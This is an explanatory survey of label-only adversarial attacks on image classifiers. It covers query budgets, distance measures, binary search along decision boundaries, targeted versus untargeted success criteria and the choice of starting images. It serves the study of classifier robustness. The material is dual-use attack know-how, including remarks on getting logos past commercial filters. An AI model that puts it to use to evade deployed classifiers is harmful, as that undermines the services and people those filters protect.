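# Targeted and untargeted label-only attacks on image classifiers, and the role of the target image

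## What a label-only attacker can see and do

In a label-only attack, an attacker tries to make an image classifier mislabel an image while seeing only the class it outputs. An image classifier is a program that uses an image's pixel values to assign it to one of K classes. Today it is usually a neural network, which computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Research on these attacks often uses labelled photographs from CIFAR-10, which has K = 10 and images of 32 × 32 pixels, and ImageNet, which has K = 1,000 and images that researchers often rescale to 224 × 224.

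Small changes to pixel values can change a classifier's answer. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2018) give the example of a network that correctly recognises a tiger cat and then answers "bus" after a slight but specific change to the pixels. An image altered in this way, in which a person still sees the cat, is called an adversarial example. The original image, which many papers call the source image, is the one that the attacker wants misclassified and that the adversarial example must resemble.

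An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier assigns the altered image any class other than the original one. A targeted attack succeeds only when the classifier assigns it the target class, which the attacker chose beforehand.

### Levels of access

How an attacker searches for such a change depends on what they can see of the classifier. An attacker with "white-box" access knows the network's structure and all its parameters, so they can compute the gradient, which shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower a given class's score, and how steeply. An attacker with score-based access can only submit images and read the scores. An attacker with label-only access sees only the top-ranked class for each submitted image. A query is one image submitted and one label returned, and the query budget is the maximum number of queries the attacker may make.

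In a transfer attack, the attacker builds or borrows a substitute model, attacks it with full access, and hopes that the resulting image also fools the victim model. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) treats transfer attacks as a separate family because the pure form never queries the victim.

Label-only access goes by several names. Brendel and his co-authors coined "decision-based", and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "hard-label" as a synonym. The phrase "label-only" comes from *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), where it refers to a ranked list of k labels without scores. Later work has mostly kept to the case k = 1, in which the attacker sees only the top label. *GuidedRay* (2026) uses a typical threat model. The attacker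 sees the top label but has no access to the architecture, parameters, gradients, scores or training data. The attacker also has a query budget, and an attack counts as a success only if the change to the original image is within a distance threshold.

An attacker who sees only labels needs far more queries than one who also sees scores. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier at three levels of access, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 5% of its range. The median attack needed 11,550 queries with all the class probabilities, 49,624 with only the top class and its probability, and 2.7 million with only the top label. The comparison is rough because each level used a different algorithm, all from 2018, and the label-only figure comes from 100 images rather than 1,000. Brendel and colleagues found a similar gap for untargeted attacks on another ImageNet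 network. DeepFool, an attack with full access, needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes through the network per image. Brendel and colleagues' label-only attack used 1.2 million forward passes when run until it stopped improving, though its changes to the image became too small to notice much earlier.

Queries cost money, take time and can reveal the attack. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, cite a limit of 1,800 requests per minute on Google's vision service at the time; at that rate, 2.7 million queries take 25 hours. They also point out that a service could treat a burst of near-identical images as fraud. Newer attacks need far fewer queries, though estimates differ. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, recent attacks without access to the model's internals typically need under 1,000 queries, but this class includes attacks that use the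 model's scores. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks from their query history, puts label-only attacks at up to tens of thousands of highly similar queries. These counts are hard to interpret without knowing the attack's goal and distance threshold.

Papers in this field often call label-only access the most realistic setting, but the evidence is mixed. Photo-tagging apps attach labels without scores, and Liu and colleagues mention medical imaging systems and commercial interfaces that deliberately withhold scores. However, when Brendel and colleagues attacked two commercial models from the company Clarifai, the service returned confidence scores for the classes it identified, and the researchers withheld them from their attack. Google's vision service also returned scores for its top classes. Real attackers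 may not use such methods at all. NIST describes an analysis of 100 adversarial images that had reached a commercial phishing detector, in which the attackers had relied on simple cropping, masking and blurring. A stronger reason to study label-only attacks is that they require so little information. Any service that answers at all gives the attacker a label, so these attacks also work where scores are available.

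### How far apart two images are

"Slightly altered" needs a measure. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, and researchers usually scale these numbers to lie between 0 and 1. Two distances dominate, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define both. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences:

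‖x − x′‖₂ = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² )

The L∞ distance ("L-infinity") is the largest single difference:

‖x − x′‖∞ = maxᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

An L2 distance is easier to picture when spread evenly over the image, as Chen and colleagues do. Dividing it by √150,528 (about 388) and multiplying by 255, the number of steps between black and white in an ordinary image file, gives the change per pixel value in grey levels. An L2 distance of 10 comes to about 6.6 grey levels, which would look like faint grain. Changing 100 pixel values from 0 to 1 and leaving the rest alone gives the same distance, but would look like specks of dirt. An L∞ distance of 0.05 rules out the specks because no value may move by more than about 13 grey levels. Every value may move that far, however, and if they all do, the L2 distance is about 19.

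The meaning of an L2 distance also depends on image size. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, so an L2 distance of 10 means a change of about 46 grey levels per value, which anyone would notice. Distances from different collections are therefore comparable only after this conversion. Neither measure tracks what people see, so a distance threshold is a convention about what counts as small. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric perfectly measures perceptual similarity, and they use these metrics largely because earlier work did.

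### Why a single label gives no slope

Suppose the attacker can read scores. Brightening a patch of the cat picture a little might lower the score for "cat" from 0.912 to 0.909. Even from such a small drop, the attacker learns which way to change the patch to lower the score, and can estimate the gradient from many such trials. The attacker then uses this estimate to change the picture in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats the process.

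With label-only access both pictures come back as "cat". The attacker learns nothing about whether the patch helped. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, put this in terms of the quantity an untargeted attack tries to push below zero, the lead of the original class over its nearest rival:

m(x) = Z(x)_y − max_{i≠y} Z(x)_i

Here Z(x)_i is the network's score for class i and y is the original class. m varies continuously with the image, so an attack can follow its slope. If the scores are replaced by the label alone, m becomes a step function that is constant within the class and jumps at its boundary. Methods that descend a slope get no direction where m is constant, and with 150,528 numbers to vary, trying combinations blindly is infeasible.

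A small change to an image alters its label only at the decision boundary, the edge between regions with different labels. The adversarial region lies across this boundary from the original image and contains every image whose label satisfies the attack's goal, however far it is from the original. For the attacker's purposes, each query shows only whether an image is in the adversarial region.

An attacker who sees only labels can still estimate a score that varies gradually. Ilyas and colleagues add random noise to many copies of an image and use how consistently the copies receive the target label as a substitute for the score the classifier withholds. This substitute falls gradually as the image nears the edge of the target class, because noise then changes the label more often. Each estimate takes many queries and is informative only if some of the noisy copies receive the target label.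 If the image is an ordinary picture of a cat and every noisy copy is still labeled a cat, the estimate for any other target class is zero.

### Starting far away and moving closer

Attacks that use gradients or scores usually start at the original image and move away from it until the label changes. A label-only attacker who starts there doesn't know which direction to move in. Moving in a random direction until the label changes does produce a misclassified image, but Brendel and colleagues note that the changes are orders of magnitude larger than those found by gradient-based or score-based attacks.

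Their attack reverses the order by starting with an image that already has a wrong label, however little it resembles the original, and moving towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong. They assume that the attacker can query any image and knows "at least one perturbation, however large, for which the perturbed sample is adversarial". For an untargeted attack, the starting image can be random noise, provided the classifier does not give the noise the original class. For a targeted attack, it can be any image that the classifier already puts in the target class. For example, an attack meant to have a tiger cat labelled "dalmatian" may start with a photograph of a dalmatian.

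"Adversarial" has an unusual meaning here, as the same paper notes in a footnote. A photograph of a dalmatian that the classifier correctly labels "dalmatian" counts as adversarial only because that label is the attacker's goal. The classifier is wrong only later, when the image is so close to the cat that a person sees a cat but the label is still "dalmatian".

The reversal also changes how an attack can fail. An attack that starts at the original image can end without finding any adversarial image. One that starts in the adversarial region and never leaves it always has an image with the right kind of label, but that image may still be too far from the original when the query budget runs out. Zheng and colleagues, who implemented 29 query-based attacks in a common framework, use the starting side as a general distinction: label-only attacks start inside the adversarial region and shrink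 the change, whereas score-based attacks start outside it and try to cross the boundary.

Brendel and his co-authors presented their method, the Boundary Attack, as the first effective attack of this kind on deep networks and natural photographs, and said that it reversed the logic of essentially all earlier attacks. That seems fair for neural networks, but the setting is older. In 2005, Lowd and Meek posed the problem for spam filters, where the attacker must find the smallest change that gets a message through, using few queries. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues extended their results in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010). Their attacker sees only "+" or "−" for each query and starts with one example on each side, the message to be sent and some message the filter accepts. The accepted message gives a first upper limit on the size of the change needed, which the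 search then lowers. This is already a form of starting far away and moving closer, but the guarantees hold only when one of the two classes forms a convex region (one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points), which is not true of image classifiers in general.

### Binary search between two images

Two images with different labels are enough to find a point on the decision boundary. Call the original image x and the starting point x₀, and mix them pixel by pixel:

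x(α) = (1 − α)·x + α·x₀

The blend (1 − α)x + αx₀ is the original image x at α = 0 and the starting point x₀ at α = 1. Since x lies outside the adversarial region and x₀ lies inside it, the line between them must cross the boundary. The attacker first queries the midpoint, α = 0.5. If the midpoint is adversarial, there is a crossing between 0 and 0.5; if not, there is one between 0.5 and 1. The attacker keeps the half known to contain a crossing and queries its midpoint next.

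Ten queries narrow the location to 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024 of the line. If the two images are an L2 distance of 80 apart, the remaining uncertainty is about 0.08, far less than one grey level per pixel value. Each further query halves the uncertainty, so narrowing an interval of length D to a tolerance η takes ⌈log₂(D/η)⌉ queries, a formula that Nelson and colleagues already use. Chen and colleagues want a much finer result because their method estimates a gradient direction at the boundary, and the estimate gets worse when the point is off the boundary. For the L2 distance, they stop at a fraction d^(−3/2) of the line, where d is the number of pixel values. This takes 26 queries for d = 150,528. The attacker keeps the endpoint on the adversarial side so that the image still satisfies the goal.

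If the attacker has a direction but no second image, Cheng and colleagues first move away from the original image in equal steps until the label changes, and then run the binary search within the last step. This gives the boundary distance, which is how far one must go from the original image in that direction to reach the adversarial region. Unlike the label, this distance usually changes only slightly when the direction changes slightly, so the attacker can try to minimise it. But each measurement requires its own search, so a method that relies on these measurements uses up queries quickly.

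The label may change several times along the line, and binary search finds one of these crossings, not necessarily the one nearest the original. A more serious limitation is that the line covers only one direction among an enormous number. Where the fade from dalmatian to cat crosses the boundary, the picture may still look like a double exposure of the two animals, while a much smaller change in some other direction would produce the same label. A label-only attack uses most of its queries to find that direction.

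## The two success criteria

Both attack goals are yes/no tests on f(x′), the label that the model returns for a changed image x′:

untargeted: f(x′) ≠ f(x)

targeted: f(x′) = t

Here f(x) is the class the model gives the original image, and the target class t must differ from f(x). Zheng and colleagues write each test as an indicator function, which equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single indicator for both goals and changes only the condition inside it.

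In an untargeted attack, the adversarial region is everything outside the original class. In a targeted attack, it is the region of class t, which is the same for every original image. An attacker who wants the label "dalmatian" has to reach the same set of images whether the original image shows a cat or a bus, though the distance will differ.

### The margin behind the label

Chen and colleagues describe both goals with a margin S, which they compute from the score F_c(x′) of each class c. Writing y for the original class f(x):

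untargeted: S(x′) = max_{c≠y} F_c(x′) − F_y(x′)

targeted: S(x′) = F_t(x′) − max_{c≠t} F_c(x′)

The attack succeeds if and only if S is above zero, and the decision boundary is where S equals zero. An untargeted attack succeeds if any of the K − 1 other classes outscores the original class, whereas a targeted attack succeeds only if the target class outscores all K − 1 others, including classes unrelated to the original image.

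A label-only attacker learns only the sign of S, which is +1 for success and −1 otherwise. In a targeted attack, −1 can mean either that the image is still in its original class or that it has moved to a third class. The returned label distinguishes these cases, but the test discards that information.

### Distance threshold and query budget

The label test alone is too easy to pass, because a targeted attack that starts in the target class passes it at the first query. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) therefore count a targeted attack as successful only if it brings the L2 distance to the original below 25.89. They chose this threshold to match an L∞ limit of 0.05. Their images have 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, and changing every value by 0.05 gives an L2 distance of 0.05 × √268,203 ≈ 25.89.

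*GuidedRay* counts an attack as successful if it finds an x′ in the adversarial region with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε after at most Q queries, where ε is the distance threshold and Q is the query budget.

The query budget alone can determine whether an attack succeeds. Brunner and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, and the Boundary Attack succeeded on 1% of them within 500 queries and on 33% within 15,000. The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues, who had reported a 90% success rate but typically with millions of queries, succeeded on none within 15,000. A stricter threshold can't explain the difference, because any image within the original L∞ limit of 0.05 is also within the L2 limit of 25.89 that Brunner and colleagues used.

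Other papers set no threshold. Chen and colleagues look for the smallest change that passes the label test, and Brendel and colleagues report the median squared distance over all images. Without a threshold, every run that has a starting point produces a result, so attacks are compared by the size of the change rather than by success rate.

### Boundary distance for each goal

For a direction d of length 1, the boundary distance is

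g(d) = inf { r > 0 : x + r·d is in the adversarial region }

The infimum, "inf", is the largest number that no member of the set falls below. Here it is the smallest such r, or the distance to the region's edge if the edge itself lies just outside the region. In an untargeted attack, g(d) is the distance at which the label first stops being f(x), and in a targeted attack, g_t(d) is the distance at which it first becomes t. If the ray never enters the region, the set is empty, and Ma and colleagues define g(d) as +∞. Cheng and colleagues, who introduced the definition for both goals, note that pixel values have limits, so the search must stop where the image would leave the permitted range.

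*GuidedRay* uses a variant for the L∞ distance in which every entry of d is +1 or −1, so moving by r along d changes every pixel value by r.

In an untargeted attack, g(d) is the distance along direction d to the edge of the original class, and it doesn't matter which classes lie beyond that edge. In a targeted attack, the ray may pass through several other classes before it reaches t, or it may never reach t, in which case g(d) is infinite. Infinite values are therefore a much bigger problem in targeted attacks. A straight line from the original image to an image that the model already classifies as t is certain to reach t, which is one reason attackers use target images.

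### The untargeted distance is the smallest targeted distance

Every image outside the original class belongs to exactly one of the K − 1 other classes. The untargeted region is therefore the union of the K − 1 targeted regions:

{x′ : f(x′) ≠ y} = ⋃_{t≠y} {x′ : f(x′) = t}

A ray enters a union when it enters the first of its parts, so for every direction d:

g_untargeted(d) = min_{t≠y} g_t(d)

The same holds for the smallest distance over all directions. If ρ_t is the distance from the original to the nearest image of class t, then the nearest untargeted adversarial image is at distance

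ρ_untargeted = min_{t≠y} ρ_t

DeepFool uses this relation directly. As Brendel and colleagues describe it, the attack estimates the distance to the border of every other class and steps towards the nearest one.

Ilyas et al. and Brunner et al. both call the targeted task strictly harder. The identity supports a slightly weaker claim, that it is never easier, because every targeted success is also an untargeted success with the same change to the image and the same number of queries. But if t is the nearest class, the smallest possible change is the same for both goals. When K = 2, there is only one other class, so the two tests are identical. Ilyas et al. mention a real two-class service, a Clarifai model that judges only whether an image is safe for work.

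The identity applies to the best possible adversarial images, which an attack may not find. Brendel and colleagues ran their attack ten times on the same image, and the runs ended at two different solutions, one with about twice the mean squared change of the other. An untargeted attack can likewise get stuck near a distant class, and may then return a larger change than a targeted attack aimed at a nearby class.

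### An example with four classes

Suppose an image has only two pixel values, u and v, which may take any value, and a classifier has four classes with these scores:

- A = 0
- B = u − 1
- C = v − 2
- D = u + v − 5

The original image is (0, 0). Its scores are 0, −1, −2 and −5, so its class is A.

B first overtakes A at (1, 0), at distance 1. C first overtakes A at (0, 2), at distance 2. In both places the other scores are lower, so these are the nearest points of B and C. (Exactly on a border the scores tie; "nearest point" here means the point on the edge of the region.)

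The classifier answers D only where D has the highest score. D scores higher than B when v > 4 and higher than C when u > 3, and if both hold, it also scores higher than A. The region of D therefore has its corner at (3, 4), which is its nearest point to the original, at distance √(9 + 16) = 5. At that corner B, C and D all have a score of 2 while A has a score of 0. D's region borders on those of B and C, but not on A's. The line u + v = 5, where D and A have equal scores, comes closer to the original, at a distance of √12.5 ≈ 3.54. But at its closest point, (2.5, 2.5), B has a score of 1.5, so the classifier answers B.

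The table gives the boundary distance for each class along four directions.

| Direction | B | C | D | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards (1, 0) | 1 | ∞ | ∞ | 1 |
| towards (0, 1) | ∞ | 2 | ∞ | 2 |
| towards (1, 1) | 1.41 | ∞ | 5.66 | 1.41 |
| towards (3, 4) | 1.67 | ∞ | 5 | 1.67 |
| smallest over all directions | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

In every row, the untargeted distance equals the smallest of the other three. The best direction for reaching D is poor for an untargeted attack because it leaves A only at a distance of 1.67, and the best direction for leaving A never reaches D. With a distance threshold of 3, an untargeted attack and targeted attacks on B and C can succeed, but a targeted attack on D cannot, however many queries it uses.

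The goal also changes how an attacker uses the same answer from the classifier. Suppose the attacker has an image at (4.5, 6), which the classifier labels D, and runs a binary search on the line between it and the original. The line is 7.5 long, and the classifier labels its midpoint, (2.25, 3), B. That label is a success for an untargeted attack, so the search continues in the half nearer the original and ends at distance 1.67 from it. If the attack targets D, the label is a failure, and the search continues in the other half and ends at distance 5.

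### Landing in a third class

The image (2.5, 2.5) has moved from class A to class B. Its untargeted margin is +1.5 and its targeted margin for D is −1.5, so the untargeted attack succeeds but the targeted attack fails. Ilyas and colleagues state that a targeted attack fails if the model gives the final image any class other than the target, including its true class.

Whether an attack can end in a third class depends on where it starts. A score-based attack that starts at the original image may cross into a third class and run out of queries there. A label-only attack that starts in class t and accepts only images with that label can't end in a third class. It still queries images from third classes during the search, and these queries use up part of the budget even though it rejects the images.

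### Does merging the other classes make the two goals the same?

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Gradient Priors*, give formulas only for the targeted goal. They argue that grouping all classes except the original into a single class, "others", turns an untargeted attack into a targeted attack on that class, so they need to consider only targeted attacks.

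This is correct for the label test. The attacker can do the merging alone, by replacing any label other than the original class with "others". The merged label is "others" exactly when f(x′) ≠ y. Any algorithm that needs only a yes or no can then run unchanged.

The margin depends on how the scores of the merged classes are combined. If the score of "others" is the highest score among the merged classes, the targeted formula becomes Chen and colleagues' untargeted formula. Adding the scores instead, which might seem more natural if they are probabilities, gives a different classifier. For an image with probabilities of 0.4 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.3 for bus, the original model predicts "cat", but the merged classifier would already predict "others", with a probability of 0.6.

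The claim doesn't hold for the size of the region or for how hard it is to find. "Others" contains every class except one. In the four-class example, three quarters of all directions from the original enter it, at a distance of 1 in the best case, while only a quarter enter D, at a distance of at least 5. On real networks, *GuidedRay* tested sign directions that pointed towards randomly chosen images from outside the target class. These reached the target in 21% of attempts on CIFAR-10 but only 0.5% on ImageNet. Random noise, which can start an untargeted attack, is therefore rarely enough to start a targeted one.

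The conversion also works in only one direction, because a targeted algorithm can pursue "others" but an untargeted algorithm has no way to steer towards t. For example, Ma and colleagues note that the RayS attack, which searches through sign directions, supports only the untargeted setting. *GuidedRay* tested RayS in a targeted setting, where it did not consistently improve on existing targeted attacks.

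The shape of the boundary can also differ. In the example, the region of A is the set with u < 1 and v < 2, and an untargeted attack works along its outer edge. The region of D is a quarter-plane with its corner pointing towards the original, and a targeted attack has to find that corner. According to *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier label-only attack, CGBA, showed that the decision boundaries of real classifiers curve differently for the two goals. CGBA uses a separate algorithm for each. Liu, Huang and colleagues are right that one notation is enough for both goals, but the goals may still need different attack designs.

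### Originals that the model already gets wrong

Chen and colleagues define the untargeted goal by the model's label for the original image, f(x). Zheng and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Liu, Huang and colleagues use the true label. In their problem statement, Cheng and colleagues require f(x′) to differ from f(x), but they use the true label when they define the boundary distance.

The definitions agree whenever the model labels the original image correctly. They differ when, for example, it labels a photograph of a cat "dog". If the reference is the true label, the unchanged photograph already passes the untargeted test at distance zero. If the reference is the predicted label, the attacker has to change the image until the model stops labeling it "dog". The nearest other class may well be "cat", and the attack would then count as a success even though it corrected the model's label.

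The ImageNet network that both Ilyas and colleagues and Brunner and colleagues attacked is right about 78% of the time, so in a random sample roughly 22% of the images would pass the true-label untargeted test before the first query. Both papers ran targeted attacks, where the problem is rare because a misclassified original passes at once only if the model mistakes it for t. Ma and colleagues and *GuidedRay* avoid the problem by attacking only images that the model classifies correctly.

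### Near-synonymous classes

Brunner and colleagues use two ImageNet classes, Egyptian cat and Persian cat, to show how easily an untargeted attack can succeed. Making the model confuse one with the other counts as a success, even though few people would care about the mistake.

Such pairs can make the untargeted distance very small without bringing any other class closer. Suppose someone splits class A of the example into two nearly identical classes, with a border 0.1 from the original image, and leaves B, C and D unchanged. The untargeted distance falls from 1 to 0.1, while the distance to D is still 5. An untargeted result therefore depends partly on how finely the classes are divided, so it is risky to compare untargeted distances between models with different class lists.

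Targeted attacks have the same weakness if the attacker picks the near-synonym as the target. A criterion between the two goals may be closer to what an attacker wants. Let T be a set of acceptable labels, and count x′ as a success if f(x′) is in T. The attack is targeted if T contains only t, and untargeted if T contains every class except the original. For an image of a cat, T could contain every class that is not a kind of cat, so that confusing one kind of cat with another would not count as a success. The boundary distance is the minimum of g_t(d) over the classes in T, so adding classes to T can lower the distance but never raise it.

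Label-only attacks can handle such criteria without modification. Brendel and colleagues say their attack works with basically any criterion for which the attacker can find an adversarial image to start from. *Foolbox* (2017), a software toolbox of attacks by Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, lets users define their own criteria.

### Top-k criteria

Some services return a ranked list of labels, and an attacker may want to remove the original class from the list, not just from first place. Brendel and colleagues call this top-k misclassification, which requires that the k highest-ranked classes exclude the original. *Foolbox* includes it alongside the two basic tests. It also includes thresholds on the probability of the original or target class, but an attacker who sees only labels can't check those. An attacker who sees only the top label also can't check the top-k test for k above 1.

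Reza and colleagues, whose attack uses scores, also define a targeted version. The attacker names k classes, and the attack succeeds if these are exactly the model's top k, in any order. If each image has one true class, the union argument still applies, with sets of classes in place of single classes. The untargeted top-k region is the union of the targeted regions for all sets of k classes that leave out the original. An untargeted attack may produce any of these sets, and on ImageNet there are 999 of them for k = 1 and about 8.2 trillion for k = 5.

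In the four-class example with k = 2, two classes have to overtake A. The distances are:

| Target set | Nearest point | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | (1, 2) | 2.24 |
| B and D | (3, 2) | 3.61 |
| C and D | (1, 4) | 4.12 |

The untargeted distance is again the smallest. It is 2.24, up from 1 for k = 1, because removing the original from the top two is harder than removing it from first place. Getting D into the top two is easier than getting it into first place, because D no longer has to rank above both B and C.

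Naming more targets usually makes the attack harder. Hu and colleagues tested this in *TₖML-AP* (2021), using a white-box attack on models that give an image several labels at once. On both of their datasets, the targeted success rate fell as the number of targets, k, rose, and targets far from the true labels were the hardest.

A ranked list can also help an attacker who needs the target class to rank first. If the target class moves from fourth place to second, the attacker knows that the last change helped, even though the top label is still the same.

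### Services that may answer "none"

The tests so far assume that the model always returns one of K classes. Many commercial services can also return no class. Brendel and colleagues attacked two such Clarifai models, one that recognises over 500 brands and another that recognises over 10,000 celebrities. They cropped photographs with a clearly visible logo or face to 100 × 100 pixels and kept those that the service identified correctly. They ran their attack untargeted and counted a different brand, a different celebrity or "none" as success.

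After the attack, the brand model labelled four of the five images shown in the paper as "No Logo" and one as Warner Brothers. The celebrity model labelled all five of its images as another named person. The Clarifai models were generally harder to fool than ImageNet networks. For a few images, the mean squared change was as small as on ImageNet, around 10⁻⁷, but for most it was between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that larger range corresponds to a typical change of about 8 to 25 grey levels per value. Brendel and colleagues describe slightly noticeable noise in some of the results.

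"None" is formally one more class, so all the definitions still apply, but the untargeted goal then covers two different aims. One is to get a logo past a filter. This requires the answer "none", so an attacker could run a targeted attack with that as the target class, starting from any picture without a logo. The other is to make one company's logo pass for another's, and "none" doesn't help with that. The brand experiment shows that hiding a logo was possible, but only one image ended as a different brand, so it provides little evidence of how easily an attacker can turn one logo into another. An untargeted success rate for such a service is easier to interpret if the two outcomes are counted separately.

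A service's list of classes may also be secret. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google's vision service, it had several thousand classes but no published list of them, and the number of labels it returned varied from query to query. The lack of a list is a problem only for a targeted attacker, who has to know that the target class exists. The simplest proof is an image for which the service returns that label.

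*Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2018) describes a score-based attack in which "none" is the starting class. The attack first treats the service as a model with only two classes, "non-object" and "is object", and lowers the score of "non-object" until it drops out of the returned list. This stage is an untargeted attack on two merged classes. The attacker then chooses a target from the labels now in the list and raises its score. This second stage resembles a targeted attack but is easier, because the image is already close to the target class and the attacker did not have to name that class before the first query.

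## What it means to match a target image

A targeted label-only attack starts with an original image x, a target class t, and a target image x_t that the model already puts in class t. From these it produces a new image x′. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025) gives an example in which the original is a photograph of a spoonbill and the target image is a photograph of a bee-eater. The attack succeeds if x′ is still close to the spoonbill photograph but the model labels it "bee-eater".

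An attack's result x′ matches the target image x_t if the model gives both the same label, f(x′) = f(x_t). The test doesn't compare their pixels. Two photographs of bee-eaters that the model labels correctly therefore give the attack the same goal, although attacks that start from them may produce different images.

### Opposite uses of the term

Papers use "target image" in opposite senses. Brendel and colleagues usually call x the original image, but they also describe their attack as reducing the distance to "the target image", meaning the original. *QEBA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2020), which presents a label-only attack that builds on HopSkipJumpAttack, uses the term this way throughout. In its first diagram, the attacker wants a picture that looks like a cat but gets the label "fish". The cat is the "target-image", and the attack starts from a "source-image" that the model labels "fish".

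Swaminathan and Akgün reverse the two terms, calling the spoonbill the source and the bee-eater the target. The attack in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) also starts from the target image. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016), which describes an attack with a different goal, uses both "target" and "guide" for the image to be imitated.

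| Work | Image the result must resemble | Image from the other class |
|---|---|---|
| Brendel and colleagues | original image, sometimes target image | sample of the target class |
| Li and colleagues | target-image | source-image |
| Swaminathan and Akgün | source image | target image |
| Dong and colleagues | original image | target image |
| Sabour and colleagues | source image | guide image, sometimes target image |

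Summaries can add to the confusion about target images. *Back in Black* (2021), which compares attacks, describes QEBA as moving towards "the target adversarial image", but that image is the unaltered original.

A label-only paper's distance measure is the easiest way to tell which sense of "target image" it uses, because the attack is always designed to end close to the original image. Li and colleagues report the mean squared error between the result and the "target-image", and Swaminathan and Akgün report the L2 distance to the "source image", so both terms refer to the original. "Target model" is a separate term that usually means the model under attack.

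### Class and image as separate inputs

Attack software can take the target class and the starting image as separate inputs. In Foolbox 2.0, an older release, a user sets a targeted goal with `TargetClass(22)`, which specifies class number 22 and contains no image. The user can also give the Boundary Attack a starting point, which Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks* page recommends "especially to initialize a targeted attack", or name another attack that will find one.

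It is easy to set the starting image and forget to set the criterion. The default criterion in that version is ordinary misclassification, so a user who starts from a photograph of a dalmatian but leaves the criterion unchanged is running an untargeted attack, and the result may be in any class except the original one.

### Matching a label is not matching features

The adversarial image doesn't have to look like the target image. Brendel and colleagues started from a picture of a dalmatian and changed it towards a picture of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, it was clearly a cat, with no trace of the dog, but the model still labelled it "dalmatian".

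The result doesn't have to resemble the target image inside the network either. A neural network processes an image in layers, and the numbers it computes at an intermediate layer are the image's features at that layer. Sabour and colleagues designed an attack that matches these features. Writing φ(x) for the features of x and x_g for the guide image, they look for the x′ that solves

minimise ‖φ(x′) − φ(x_g)‖₂ subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ

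δ is usually 10 grey levels out of 255. The attack needs white-box access because it follows the gradient of the features. It requires a target image and a choice of layer but no target label (see the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*). Two photographs of dalmatians are different goals for this attack because their features differ.

The attack came close to matching the guide's features. In a late, 4,096-feature layer of the network Caffenet, the distance between the result and the guide averaged only 12% of the distance between the original and the guide. In a test on 100 random pairs of ImageNet pictures, the network gave the result the guide's class in 95% of cases and never gave it the original's class. It put the other 5% in a third class, so they would fail a targeted label test even though the attack had optimised their features to match the guide's.

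A matching label doesn't guarantee matching features. Sabour and colleagues compared their adversarial images with ones that a white-box attack had optimised only for the wrong label. Their own images had features close to those of natural images in the new class, but the label-optimised images did not.

They did not test label-only attacks, but the result of such an attack normally lies very close to the decision boundary, where the target class barely has the highest score. A clear photograph of a dalmatian usually has a much larger gap between its top two scores. At least the final scores of the two pictures are therefore likely to differ, though a label-only attacker can't check any of this.

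A match also holds only for the model that returned the label. Sabour and colleagues tested images made for one network on other networks, which misclassified 54% of them on average, but usually not as the guide image's class.

### When the model mislabels the target image

Suppose an attacker wants the label "dalmatian" and has a photograph of a dalmatian that the model labels "English setter". A person would call it a good picture of the target class, but it lies outside the adversarial region because that region contains only images the model labels "dalmatian".

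An attacker who doesn't notice this can waste the first stage of the attack. Binary search works only if the far end of the line has the right label. If the model labels no image on the line "dalmatian", every query fails and the search keeps the half nearer the photograph each time. After ten queries, it returns almost the same photograph it started with, which still has the wrong label.

The attacker can prevent this by querying the model with the photograph at the start. If the model labels it "English setter", the attacker can try another photograph, or accept "English setter" as the target class if any wrong breed will do. Conversely, a picture of a spotted cushion that the model labels "dalmatian" is a valid target image, even though it shows no dog.

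The problem rarely appears in experiments because researchers filter their images first. Li and colleagues used 50 pairs of images, and Swaminathan and Akgün used 1,000. In both studies, the model classified both images in each pair correctly. An attacker using unfiltered photographs would run into the problem about as often as the model mislabels pictures of the target class.

The attacker should also check the label at the end. Attack algorithms usually treat pixel values as continuous, but an ordinary image file allows only 256 levels for each value. Li and colleagues point out that this rounding distorts gradient estimates when an attacker uploads images to an online service, so they rounded each query image themselves and based the estimate on the change that remained. Rounding can also change the final image's label when the attacker saves the file, because it moves each value by up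 to half a grey level and binary search may have left the image much closer to the boundary than that.

### The target image passes its own label test

The target image passes the label test without any changes, so only the distance threshold makes the task difficult. This explains how Li and colleagues can report a 100% success rate for their attack.

Their results for HopSkipJumpAttack on ImageNet show how much the threshold matters. They measured mean squared error, the average squared change per pixel value, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

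| Largest mean squared error allowed | Typical change per value, in grey levels | Success within 5,000 queries | Success within 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25.5 | 76% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 8.1 | 16% | 84% |
| 0.0001 | 2.6 | 2% | 28% |

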